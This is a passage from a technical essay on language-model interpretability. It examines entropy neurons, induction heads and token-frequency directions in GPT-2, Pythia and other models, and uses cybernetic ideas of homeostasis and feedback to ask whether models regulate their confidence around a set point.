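Hedging raises the loss by about 0.006 nats when the favoured token is right and lowers it by about 1.19 nats when the token is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong on more than about one in 210 such predictions. Without the neuron, the probability the model assigns to the favoured token implies an error rate of about one in 400, so hedging helps only if the model is overconfident.

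The example also shows that a large percentage change in entropy, such as the 70% figure, can be small in absolute terms. Removing the neuron here would reduce the entropy by 63%, but that is only 0.03 nats. When the model is almost certain, a moderate rescaling can cause a large percentage change.

In the duplicated passages, the copied token is always correct. Neuron 11.2378 is highly active there, even though extra entropy can only increase the loss wherever the model already ranks that token first. In natural text, repeated phrases end, and a model that keeps copying past that point makes a confident error. A neuron that raises entropy whenever the model copies could therefore reduce the average loss over the training text, even though it makes the model less confident than it should be on exact duplicates.

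### Switching off the induction heads

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause entropy neurons to activate during repeated text. They switched off the three heads in GPT-2 Small with the highest prefix-matching scores: L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. To do this, they forced each head to put all its attention on the first token of the text, as inactive heads tend to do. For comparison, they did the same to heads from layers 5 and 6 that had low prefix-matching scores and usually attended to the first token anyway.

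Neuron 11.2378's activation normally averaged about 9 during the repeat. Switching off L5H1 reduced this to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching them off together with L5H1 reduced the activation further, close to its level in the first half. Switching off the comparison heads had little effect. Induction heads therefore cause most of the neuron's extra activity during a repeat.

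Three other entropy neurons also became much less active without L5H1. The head raised 11.2870's activation on the first few tokens of the repeat and lowered it on the rest. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that L5H1 specializes in long matches, where several tokens in a row have occurred before. Its output could therefore carry information about how far a repeat has progressed, which would explain why 11.2870 fires only near the start.

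The induction heads affect the neurons mostly through other components. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the first half of each input with unrelated text, so that the second half no longer repeated anything. They then calculated how much each earlier component contributed to a neuron's input with and without the repeat. Only neuron 11.2870 received a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. For the neurons that became more active during a repeat, the heads' direct contribution was often negative, even though switching the heads off made the neurons less active. Components in between must therefore reverse the sign of the signal. The likely candidates are the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and L11H8, a head in the last layer, which all had strong direct effects.

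### Excess confidence or a copying cue

These results fit two explanations of what activates neuron 11.2378. It may respond to a signal that the prediction is more certain than it should be, or to a cue that the model is copying, which tends to go with overconfidence in the training text. Both would produce hedging, but only the first would give the model information about a deviation that it could correct.

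A single neuron can't compute the entropy itself, because it takes one dot product with the residual stream, whereas entropy depends on the exponentials of all the logits. Earlier layers would have to estimate both the model's confidence and the prediction's reliability, then write the difference in a direction that the neuron reads. A last-layer neuron also gets no feedback on its effect, because only the final normalization and the unembedding use its output. That effect can return to the network only through the token the model then produces.

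Stolfo and colleagues favour the copying cue, though they describe their evidence as preliminary. They replaced each induction head's output during the repeat with its average output over the repeat. The average keeps what all copying has in common but removes the information about which token to copy. If neuron 11.2378 needed only the general cue, its activation should stay high after the replacement. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8 when they replaced the top head's output, compared with about 4 when they switched the head off.

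This result does not rule out that the neurons respond to confidence. Other heads may have kept the prediction confident after the replacement, which would have kept such neurons active. Measuring the prediction's entropy in the same runs, without the entropy neurons' own contribution, would show whether confidence had dropped.

Another part of the test added the heads' average output during the first half, where nothing repeats. Under the simplest version of the cue explanation, this should have made the neurons fire, but it had little effect. Stolfo and colleagues speculate that later components require two signals at once, one from induction heads and one from heads that detect duplicate tokens. A neuron that responds to excess confidence would also have stayed inactive, because a false copying signal doesn't necessarily make the model confident.

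The neurons' behaviour on long duplicates is harder to reconcile with the idea that they respond to excess confidence. As an exact repeat continues, there is more evidence that copying will succeed, so a good estimate of excess confidence should fall. Stolfo and colleagues report that most of the entropy neurons, including 11.2378, increase in activation over the course of the repeat. That pattern fits neurons that respond to a copying cue, or to confidence itself, whether or not it is justified. Neuron 11.2870's activation declines over the same stretch, so it and 11.2378 cannot be responding to the same quantity in the same way.

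A correlation with output entropy doesn't help us choose between these explanations. For example, the null-space signal that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B helps cause the entropy it correlates with, so the two could correlate even if entropy had no effect on the signal.

An experiment that varied confidence, accuracy and repetition separately could distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the activation each one predicts for neuron 11.2378.

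| Situation | Reads confidence | Reads excess confidence | Reads a copying cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat; model confident and nearly always right | High | Low | Low |
| No repeat; model confident but often wrong | High | High | Low |
| Exact repeat; model confident and nearly always right | High | Low | High |
| Exact repeat; researcher lowers the confidence | Low | Low | High |

The first three rows need only a large sample of text, sorted by whether the model is copying, how confident it is without its entropy neurons, and how often predictions of that kind are right. Stock phrases such as "the United States of" could serve as examples for the first row.

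Testing the last row requires an intervention. Just before the last MLP, a researcher could subtract the part of the residual stream that favours the copied token, leaving the induction heads and the components after them untouched. If neuron 11.2378's activation fell in proportion to the model's confidence, the neuron would be responding to confidence or something close to it. If the activation stayed near 9, the copying cue would be the better explanation. Any change to the stream might affect the neuron's input directly, so a control would subtract an equally long vector that favours an unrelated token. A researcher could also run the reverse test by adding confidence in text without repetition and checking whether the activation rises.

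### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

If entropy neurons suppress copying, ablating them should make copying more common. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with their false-statement prompts, where copying leads to the false answer. For each fact, they chose the three false answers that the model gave the lowest probability, so that it was unlikely to have learned them. They compared the answers that switched category after mean ablation of the entropy neurons with those that switched after ablation of 100 equally large sets of random neurons.

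In Microsoft's Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge switched to the prompt's answer after the ablation, compared with an average of 0.3% for the random sets. Some answers that had come from stored knowledge also switched. For example, given the false statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, the model completed the repeated sentence with "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" after it. These switches were rarer, at 0.4%, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

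The other models gave mixed results. Bracketed figures in the table are averages for random neurons. The last column gives the percentile of the entropy neurons among the random sets, counting every change of category.

| Model | From neither to the prompt's answer (%) | From stored knowledge to the prompt's answer (%) | Percentile, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 99 |
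| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 91 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The first column supports this in four of the five models, although the margin in Pythia is small. The second column covers real conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge, where the entropy neurons exceeded the random sets only in Mistral and, narrowly, in Phi-1.5. In Mistral and Pythia, between 7% and 9% of random sets changed at least as many answers overall as the entropy neurons did, so their effect was not clearly special in those models.

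Answers that match neither source are also hard to interpret. Some are correct. For example, Llama-3-8B correctly named Burns as the capital of Harney County, but its stored answer was recorded as "Oregon". Removing the entropy neurons also moved 1.1% of these answers towards stored knowledge in Phi-1.5 and 3.1% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for random neurons, so part of the effect is not specific to copying.

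Tighidet and colleagues' ablation removed only the variation in each neuron's activation from prompt to prompt. They calculated the neuron's average activation over the same set of prompts, all of which contain a repeated phrase, so the average includes its typical response to a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues instead clipped activations to an average from text without the repeat. Using such an average on the conflict prompts would be a stronger test of whether these neurons restrain copying.

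Tighidet and colleagues ablated 12 of the 8,192 neurons in Phi-1.5's last layer. Their preprint gives this share as 1.5%, which is ten times too high. The published version corrects it to 1.5 per thousand.

Even a few changed answers count against the idea that entropy neurons only adjust confidence. Since the models always chose the most probable token, the ablation must have changed the order of the leading tokens. A change in confidence alone could make copying less frequent only if the model sampled its answers at random, because a flatter distribution gives the alternatives to the copied token more probability. A small direct effect on the logits would be enough to reorder two nearly tied answers, which may be why so few answers changed.

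The average loss can hide changes in how a model ranks tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss by 0.1% and the entropy by more than 3%, and it presents the small change in loss as evidence that these neurons don't affect the ranking. However, hedging raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so the average can stay almost the same whether or not the ranking changes. Counting how often the top token changes is a more direct test.

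## What distinguishes a set point from redundancy

Suppose an experiment showed that neuron 11.2378 responds to excess confidence. The model would hold its confidence near a set point only if that response also brought confidence back after a disturbance. A quantity can return to its old value even when nothing senses it. Biologists and engineers have named several ways a quantity can stay steady, and most of them do not need a set point.

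### Ways for a quantity to stay steady

According to StatPearls' *Physiology, Homeostasis*, the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis in 1926 to clarify Claude Bernard's earlier idea of the body's internal environment. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who studied control in animals and machines, collected examples of homeostasis. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes how the body keeps blood glucose between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When the level falls below about 0.07%, adrenaline from the adrenal glands makes the liver convert stored glycogen to glucose and release it. A falling level also stimulates the appetite. When the level rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take up glucose from the blood. Above 0.18%, the kidneys also excrete glucose.

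Ashby's other examples, such as body temperature and blood pressure, follow the same pattern. When a disturbance starts to push a quantity outside its limits, the initial change activates a mechanism that opposes the disturbance and reduces the deviation. This is negative feedback. The set point is the value the mechanism returns the quantity to, such as the temperature on a thermostat's dial. StatPearls credits the concept to James Hardy and allows the set point to be a range.

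Bechtel and Bich (2024) write in *Situating homeostasis in organisms* that Bernard and Cannon understood regulation broadly, and that researchers in cybernetics, Ashby's field, narrowed the idea to negative feedback. The narrow sense is more useful for studying language models, because almost any stable output would count as homeostasis in a broad enough sense.

Feedforward compensation responds to a sign that a disturbance is coming, before the regulated quantity has changed. The Life Lines blog post *Historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019) gives the example of an animal that releases digestive enzymes at the sight of food. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) contrasts a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches with a water bath controlled by a thermostat. The mouse reacts to the threat and avoids injury, but the thermostat can't detect a cold flask until the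 flask has begun to cool the water.

Feedforward compensation can cancel a disturbance completely, but only if it detects a sign of that particular disturbance. Feedback works against disturbances from any source, but it needs a deviation to act on. Ashby points out that the more constant a feedback regulator keeps the quantity, the less information it receives about the disturbance it has to counter.

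A fixed opposing weight, or counterweight, is a very simple kind of feedforward compensation. If a tax takes 80% of every bonus, a worker who loses a $1,000 bonus ends up only $200 poorer, because the tax on the bonus disappears too. But the tax doesn't hold the worker's income near a target. If a thief takes $1,000, the tax office pays nothing back. In a language model, a later component could similarly subtract 80% of whatever an earlier component adds.

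Redundancy means that several components can do the same job and none of them senses a regulated quantity. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates redundancy with a boat that has two engines. It contrasts this with degeneracy, where parts with different structures can perform the same function, as sails and oars can both move a boat. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally popularized the term degeneracy. A language model shows redundancy in the engineering sense when it loses an attention head and a similar head does the same work, and degeneracy when an MLP neuron produces the same effect from different inputs.

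Degeneracy and homeostasis can occur together. The liver, the kidneys and the appetite are very different mechanisms with the same effect on blood glucose, and all of them respond to its level. Overlapping components in a model therefore do not rule out a set point, but they are another possible explanation for recovery after an ablation.

Finally, a quantity can stay steady passively. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. Hair slows the loss of body heat without responding to temperature, which Life Lines calls buffering. In one of Ashby's examples, small muscles in the skin raise the hair in the cold, which makes it part of a feedback mechanism.

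### Targets without sensors

A system can have a target without having a sensor if the target is defined by what the system does after a disturbance. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

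One of his examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps move the new value back towards the answer, and with enough time the program gives the same result as it would have otherwise. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after such an interruption.

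A satellite may stay in the same orbit for years, but if something changes its velocity slightly, it moves to a new orbit and has no tendency to go back, so it is not an optimizing system in this sense. Steadiness without disturbances is therefore not evidence of a target. Similarly, a language model whose average entropy is about the same on two large samples of web text may have no tendency to return to that entropy after a disturbance.

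Flint's definition is deliberately broad. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which has no separate part that steers its growth. He treats optimization as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. He also asks how easily a small change can give the system a different target. A small change to a robot's memory can make the robot carry a vase to another place, but a small change to a ball in a valley generally won't make it settle somewhere else.

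A thermostat is like the robot in this respect, because turning the dial changes the temperature the room returns to. If a small change to one signal shifted the confidence a language model returns to, and the model still corrected disturbances around the new level, that would be good evidence for a set point.

### The argument for a set point

The argument that a model regulates its confidence has two premises and a conclusion:

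1. After varied disturbances, the quantity returns to nearly its earlier value.
2. The return depends on something that senses the quantity.
3. Therefore the quantity has a target state, and the system holds it near a set point.

A thermostat satisfies both premises. The room returns to about 20°C after someone opens a window or after guests warm it, provided the system can cool as well as heat. The return depends on the sensor, so if someone wraps it in ice, the heating stays on and the room becomes too hot.

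That false reading is a useful test because it separates the sensor's signal from the temperature of the room, and the room follows the signal. No one can do the same to a ball in a bowl. The bowl "senses" the ball's position only in the loose sense that the force on the ball depends on it. The force isn't a separate signal that could be wrong while the ball is at the bottom. The ball therefore satisfies the premise about return but not the one about sensing, so it has a target in Flint's sense but not a set point like a thermostat's.

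A spare tyre meets neither premise. It restores the car after a puncture, but does not help with an overinflated tyre, an icy road or a second puncture. The driver does sense something before fitting it, but only that a tyre has failed. A driver who checked the pressure every morning and added or released air would be regulating a quantity. In a language model, a backup head that becomes active when another head's output is missing would resemble the driver who fits the spare.

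Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers on control theory in psychology, makes the premise about sensing more exact. A control system must contain a signal that represents the quantity and a reference signal that specifies its desired state. The difference between them, the error signal, must drive an output, and the output must affect the quantity. These requirements lead to a procedure that psychologists call the test for the controlled variable:

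1. Choose a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, and calculate how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Measure how far it moves. If it moves about as far as calculated, the system is not controlling it.
4. If it moves much less, find what opposed the disturbance, and check that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the quantity.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, predicts how a rat will press a lever for food if it is controlling its food supply. A rat that gets a pellet for every 10 presses and presses 20 times a minute earns 2 pellets a minute. If each pellet requires 20 presses, the rat should press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter keeps the requirement at 10 presses but adds 1 free pellet a minute, the rat should slow to 10 presses a minute, and with 2 free pellets a minute it should stop.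 Powers reports that these predictions agree with earlier observations of animals. Free food is an especially good test because it reaches the rat independently of the lever.

A return that depends on sensing shows that the system controls something, but the controlled quantity may not be the one the researcher measured. For example, a thermostat in the hall also keeps the bedroom fairly warm, but if someone opens the bedroom window, the bedroom gets cold and the heating barely responds. In an analysis of rats that pressed a lever to avoid shocks, Powers compared two possible controlled quantities, the probability of a shock in each interval and the rate of shocks over time. Both gave curves of about the right shape, and the only evidence favouring the probability was its closer fit.

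The conclusion therefore follows only if the premise about sensing refers to the quantity itself, not to something that usually varies with it. This matters for entropy neurons because a copying cue usually varies with confidence.

### A feedback loop and a fixed weight with the same result

Engineers measure the strength of feedback by the loop gain, which compares a correction with the deviation that caused it. If every unit of remaining deviation produces 4 units of correction, the gain is 4. (Powers gives it a minus sign, because the correction opposes the deviation.) For a disturbance d, the remaining deviation e is what is left after the correction:

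e = d − 4e, so e = d/5

A gain of G leaves 1/(1 + G) of the disturbance, so a gain of 4 leaves one fifth. In Powers's experiments, people used a control stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed it. The gain was typically at least 30, so no more than about 3% of the disturbance remained.

A fixed weight can also reduce the effect of an ablation to one fifth. Suppose component A adds 5 units to some quantity, and a later component always adds −0.8 times A's output, which is −4. Ablating A to zero removes both contributions, so the quantity falls by only 1. The later component has applied the same weight to a smaller input, but a researcher who expected a loss of 5 may conclude that a mechanism in the model detected the damage and repaired 80% of it.

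The next table compares the two mechanisms under other interventions. Component C also adds 5 units to the quantity, but the counterweight gets no input from C.

| Intervention | No compensation | Feedback with gain 4 | Counterweight on A of −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| Halve A's output | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Double A's output | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Ablate C | −5 | −1 | −5 |
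| Ablate A and add 5 units by another route | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The first three rows are identical, so neither the direction nor the size of a disturbance to A can distinguish these two mechanisms if both respond in proportion to their inputs. Real components have thresholds and limits, so an experiment that tests disturbances of several sizes can still help distinguish them.

The mechanisms differ when the disturbance comes from C. Feedback removes four fifths of it, and the counterweight removes none.

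The last row is an even stricter test, because compensation that continues after the quantity is back to normal cannot be a response to the quantity. A researcher ablates A and then restores the missing 5 units by another route, before the compensating component reads the stream. A feedback mechanism then has no deviation to correct, so it does nothing. The counterweight still receives no input from A, so it does not add its usual −4, and the quantity ends up 4 units too high.

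A feedback loop is also less sensitive to changes in its own strength than a fixed counterweight is. Halving the loop's gain from 4 to 2 raises the remaining deviation from one fifth to one third, while halving the counterweight from −0.8 to −0.4 raises it from one fifth to three fifths. A researcher could therefore test a suspected regulator by scaling its output instead of removing it.

### Whether one forward pass can contain feedback

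A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. Whether it can contain feedback depends on how one draws the causal diagram.

Ashby gives a procedure for drawing such a diagram. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, a researcher holds all the others constant, sets the first variable to different values and sees whether the second behaves differently. If it does, the researcher draws an arrow from the first to the second. Feedback exists where the arrows form a loop. In a steam engine with Watt's governor, the engine's speed changes the distance between two spinning weights, this distance changes the flow of steam, and the flow changes the speed.

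In a forward pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 10 cannot change what layer 5 has already done, so there is no feedback loop. Flint similarly classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

A loop does appear if one treats depth as time. Suppose the residual stream contains a signal that tracks confidence. Its value after layer 9 affects the output of layer 10, which becomes part of the stream that layer 11 reads. If the diagram has one box for the signal, instead of a separate box for its value after each layer, arrows run from the signal to the layers and back.

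There are good reasons to accept this. A thermostat measures the room's temperature now, and the heater changes the temperature a minute later. If we drew a separate box for the temperature at each minute, the thermostat's diagram would have no loop either. Each layer also reads the current state of the residual stream and adds something to it, which looks like a step of Flint's square-root program.

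Powers's analysis of feedback in separate steps gives this view some mathematical support, because it shows that such feedback can work if each step is small enough. With a gain of 4, a system that calculates its whole correction afresh from the last deviation becomes unstable, and a deviation of 1 becomes −3, then 13, then −51. If the output moves only a fraction K of the way towards its newly calculated value at each step, the system settles whenever K is below 0.4. One fifth of the original deviation then remains, the same as in a continuous loop.

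The same calculation also leads to the main objection. With the best value of K, 0.2, the system settles in a single step by reading a deviation of 1 and adding −0.8. If only one layer corrects confidence, its "feedback with gain 4" is just a fixed weight of −0.8. It then differs from a counterweight only in that it reads the deviation of the quantity itself rather than one contributor. Such a layer would pass the tests with component C and with the restored quantity, but it would lack a loop's tolerance for changes in its own strength, because no later layer would correct its errors.

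Another objection is that a loop applies the same rule repeatedly, whereas each layer of the models discussed here has its own weights. Layers 10 and 11 might therefore push confidence towards different values, or one or both might not push it at all. Researchers could check this by disturbing the same signal at several depths and measuring whether it always returns to the same level.

A loop can also repeat as many times as necessary, but GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. If layers 9, 10 and 11 each removed 40% of the deviation that reached them, about 22% of the original deviation would remain after the last layer.

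| Where the disturbance enters | Layers left to correct it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 9 | 3 | 22% |
| Between layers 9 and 10 | 2 | 36% |
| Between layers 10 and 11 | 1 | 60% |
| After layer 11 | 0 | 100% |

Three correcting layers would have some of a loop's tolerance. If layer 9 removed only 20% of the disturbance reaching it, 29% of an early disturbance would remain after all three layers, instead of 22%. Recovery can also weaken towards the end of the model without feedback, because late disturbances have fewer spare components and counterweights downstream.

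Treating depth as time is reasonable when several layers read the same quantity and push it towards the same value. When one layer makes a single correction, it is clearer to say which signal the layer reads than to call the correction "feedback". In either case, nothing in the forward pass can correct a disturbance that enters after the last component that reads the quantity. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so ablating one shows how it affects confidence but not whether the model would restore that confidence. Testing for restoration requires disturbing confidence earlier and checking whether the entropy neurons respond.

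The final normalization still acts after the last layer, and it is an odd case for the argument about set points. Before the learned gain, the output of RMSNorm always has a length of √d, or about 27.7 for a vector of 768 numbers. This length stays the same after any disturbance unless a researcher freezes the denominator. Length therefore satisfies both premises, but through a feedforward correction that measures the vector before rescaling it.

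Confidence does not meet the conditions for a set point, although the normalization can make it look more stable than it is. Suppose a state has a readable part of length 10 and a null-space part of length 7.5. Halving the readable part would halve the logits if the denominator stayed the same, but the denominator shrinks too, so the logits fall by only 31%. Doubling the readable part raises them by 17% instead of 100%. This rescaling is passive and has no target for confidence. Doubling the null-space part instead also lowers the logits by 31%, but here the normalization causes the change in confidence, since the logits would stay the same if the denominator were fixed.

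Two longer feedback loops extend beyond a single forward pass. One runs through the tokens the model generates, which become part of its input. Stolfo and colleagues left this loop open in their ablation experiments because they ran their models on existing passages instead of having them generate their own tokens.

The other loop is training, which changes the weights in response to errors. It has a parallel in the homeostat, a machine that Ashby built with four units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet that moved in response to electric currents from the others. If a magnet swung about 45° from its centre, a switch changed that unit's electrical settings to values from a table of random numbers, and kept changing them until the magnets returned to the centre. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets swung away from the centre until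 the switches reached settings that worked with the reversed connection.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If someone connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it keeps making every roll worse, whereas the homeostat would eventually change its own settings and level the plane. A language model's weights do not change during a forward pass, so after an ablation the model, like the automatic pilot, cannot change its own settings. It can use only the responses that training built in, and these may not oppose an artificial disturbance even if they are useful in the undamaged model.

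### Predictions for a language model

Self-repair after an ablation could come from any of these mechanisms, or from several at once. The table assumes each mechanism acts alone and that the disturbance enters early enough for later components to read it. For homeostasis, the sensor is whatever carries the signal for the regulated quantity, and the actuator is the component that changes the quantity in response. The other mechanisms have no sensor for confidence, so the sensor row gives the nearest equivalent.

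| Test | Homeostasis | Redundancy | Fixed opposition | Passive rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the quantity down, then up | Opposes both changes | Makes up for a loss but does not remove an excess | Opposes both, if they come through the signal it reads | Reduces both if they change the readable part, but by unequal amounts |
| Use unrelated sources of disturbance | Opposes all of them | Helps only where a spare component exists | Opposes only the source it reads | Reduces changes to the readable part but passes on changes in null-space length |
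| Increase the disturbance in small steps | Correction grows with the deviation until the actuator reaches its limit | A backup may do little until the main component fails | Correction stays a fixed share of the signal while the response is linear | Change follows the normalization formula |
| Remove the sensor | Recovery stops for every source | Recovery continues, unless the spare needs a signal that the main component has failed | Recovery stops for the one source it reads | Freezing the denominator stops the rescaling |
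| Give the sensor a false reading | Moves an undisturbed quantity away from its normal value | Has no effect, unless it falsely signals a failure | Changes the output according to the false signal, whatever the quantity is | Scales all the logits up or down |
| Remove the actuator | Recovery stops for every source | Recovery stops only when no spare remains | Recovery stops for one source, and the undamaged output shifts too | Not separable from freezing the denominator |
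| Leave the damage but restore the quantity by another route | Correction stops | Quantity overshoots if a spare has taken over | Quantity overshoots | No separate correction remains if the whole final state is back to normal |

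## Which quantity could be held near a set point

Running these tests on a language model requires choosing a quantity to disturb and measure, and "confidence" could refer to several. For any of them to have a set point, it must have a preferred value, and the network must be able to sense the quantity while making a prediction.

| Quantity | Stable preferred value? | Can the network sense it during one prediction? |
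|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Only one that depends on the context | Only as an estimate |
| Length of the residual stream | None that determines confidence | Yes |
| Closeness to the overall frequencies of tokens | Depends on the context and the model | Yes, through a closely related quantity |
| Calibration | Zero calibration error | No |
| Gap between confidence and an internal estimate of correctness | Zero gap | Possibly |

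### Output entropy

After "The United States of", the next token is almost certainly "America", so a good prediction has an entropy near zero. At the start of a story, hundreds of tokens are plausible and the entropy should be high. A model that returned to one fixed entropy would predict badly in both places. If GPT-2 always had an entropy of 2.88 nats, for example, it could give "America" a probability of at most 0.78, even if it spread the remainder evenly over the rest of its vocabulary. The same entropy is equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens, which is too few for the start of a story.

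The average entropy can still be steady. In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) ran models on human-written text. Entropy jumps sharply from one token to the next, so they smoothed it over a few tokens. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, the smoothed average began near 2.88 nats and fell by less than 0.003 nats per token. Most passages stayed within a band about 2 nats wide.

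This steadiness probably comes from the text. The same model averaged about 3.9 nats on fiction, so it has no single level across all text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites earlier findings that the entropy per word of human text is stable over the length of a document. A model that predicts such text well will have a steady average entropy without regulating it.

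Any plausible target for entropy must therefore change with the context. But if the target is just the entropy of the model's own prediction, the model always meets it. The idea is trivial unless the network computes a target entropy separately from its prediction and then compares the prediction's entropy with that target.

### Length of the residual stream

Length is easy to sense because every normalization step divides by a measure of it, but length doesn't determine confidence. In the earlier example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, a state with a readable part of length 10 and a null-space part of length 7.5 has a total length of 12.5 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. A state with the same total length but no null-space part has an entropy of 0.44 nats.

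Length also affects confidence only through the normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm changed neither entropy nor loss. A model might adjust the length to control its confidence, but confidence could still change while the length stayed constant.

### Closeness to token frequencies

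Without any context, a model could do no better than predict each token according to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suggested that a model might regulate its confidence by moving its prediction towards or away from the token frequency distribution (the unigram distribution). They studied Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was public and they could count its tokens.

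They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

D(P_freq ‖ P_model) = Σ_i P_freq(i) ln [P_freq(i) / P_model(i)]

Across 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies. Some of this correlation would arise in almost any model, so the correlation alone is not evidence of regulation. A very confident prediction gives most common tokens almost no probability, which makes its divergence from the token frequencies large.

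Stolfo and colleagues then looked for neurons that change this distance directly. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over all tokens, which gave a vector v with one entry per token. Adding a multiple of v to the logits promotes common tokens and suppresses rare ones. They mean-ablated one last-layer neuron at a time, which changed the logits from l to l′, and measured the change in loss. For comparison, they restored the part of the logits that lies along v to its original size:

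l̃ = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

If the neuron acts mainly by promoting or suppressing common tokens, this correction should remove most of its effect. For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, the effect on the loss shrank substantially. They also found such neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where up to about 60% of a neuron's effect depended on the frequency direction. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons changed the distance from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so the frequencies for that model came from a similar collection of web text.

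When the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M rises, the prediction usually moves closer to the token frequencies and becomes less confident. Surprisingly, the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

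The neuron had the opposite effect on passages that repeat. Its activation rose during the repeat, and clipping it to its earlier average increased the entropy, so the extra activation had been making the model more confident. A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how the same output weights could have both effects. The tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the text, and the neuron subtracts half of v from the logits.

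| Prediction | Common token | Middle token | Rare token | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the common token | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Same prediction with the neuron | 0.847 | 0.107 | 0.046 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Favours the rare token | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| Same prediction with the neuron | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.953 | 0.22 | 2.45 |

In a repeated passage, the copied token is often much rarer than its competitors, which may be why the neuron's effect reverses there. If the neuron became more active whenever confidence was too high, it would therefore lower confidence in one context and raise it further in the other. To regulate confidence in both, its activation would also have to depend on whether the model favours a common or a rare token.

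Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give a more general account. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, they found a single direction in the residual stream that the unembedding converts into approximately the token frequency distribution. They found it by fitting the unembedding matrix to the log frequencies, without running the model. The component of the final state along this direction, which they write as λ, measures how much the prediction relies on token frequencies:

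P(token | context) ∝ P_freq(token)^λ · L(token)

L comes from the rest of the state. The token frequencies count in full when λ is 1 and have no influence when it is 0. A negative λ suppresses common tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are just some of the components that write in this direction.

λ is a better candidate for a set point than entropy in one respect, because a neuron could read a component along a fixed direction with a single dot product. It also seems to have a preferred level. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell to a plateau, which was generally lower in larger models and negative in Llama-3.1-70B. When Liu and colleagues switched from one article to another partway through, λ jumped and then fell again.

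The switch made the earlier context useless for predicting the new article, so relying more on token frequencies was appropriate. The return is therefore not clear evidence of recovery from a disturbance, though it resembles one. In passages with shuffled tokens, λ stayed high throughout. λ therefore follows the information in the context. To test for a set point, a researcher would have to push the state along this direction in a middle layer, without changing the text, and see whether later layers remove the push.

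Liu and colleagues changed λ directly and found that lowering it improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experiment doesn't test whether the model corrects such a change within a prediction, because λ is a property of the final state and no later component could restore it.

### Calibration

Calibration error has an obvious ideal value of zero, but it is a property of many predictions taken together. Two models can give identical outputs on a prompt even though only one of them is calibrated. Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions, and each always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.8. Each model is calibrated on those questions only if it gets eight of them right.

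| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "The capital of France is" | Paris, 0.8 | Paris, 0.8 |
| Correct answers on the other nine questions | 7 | 4 |
| Accuracy on all ten | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.3 |

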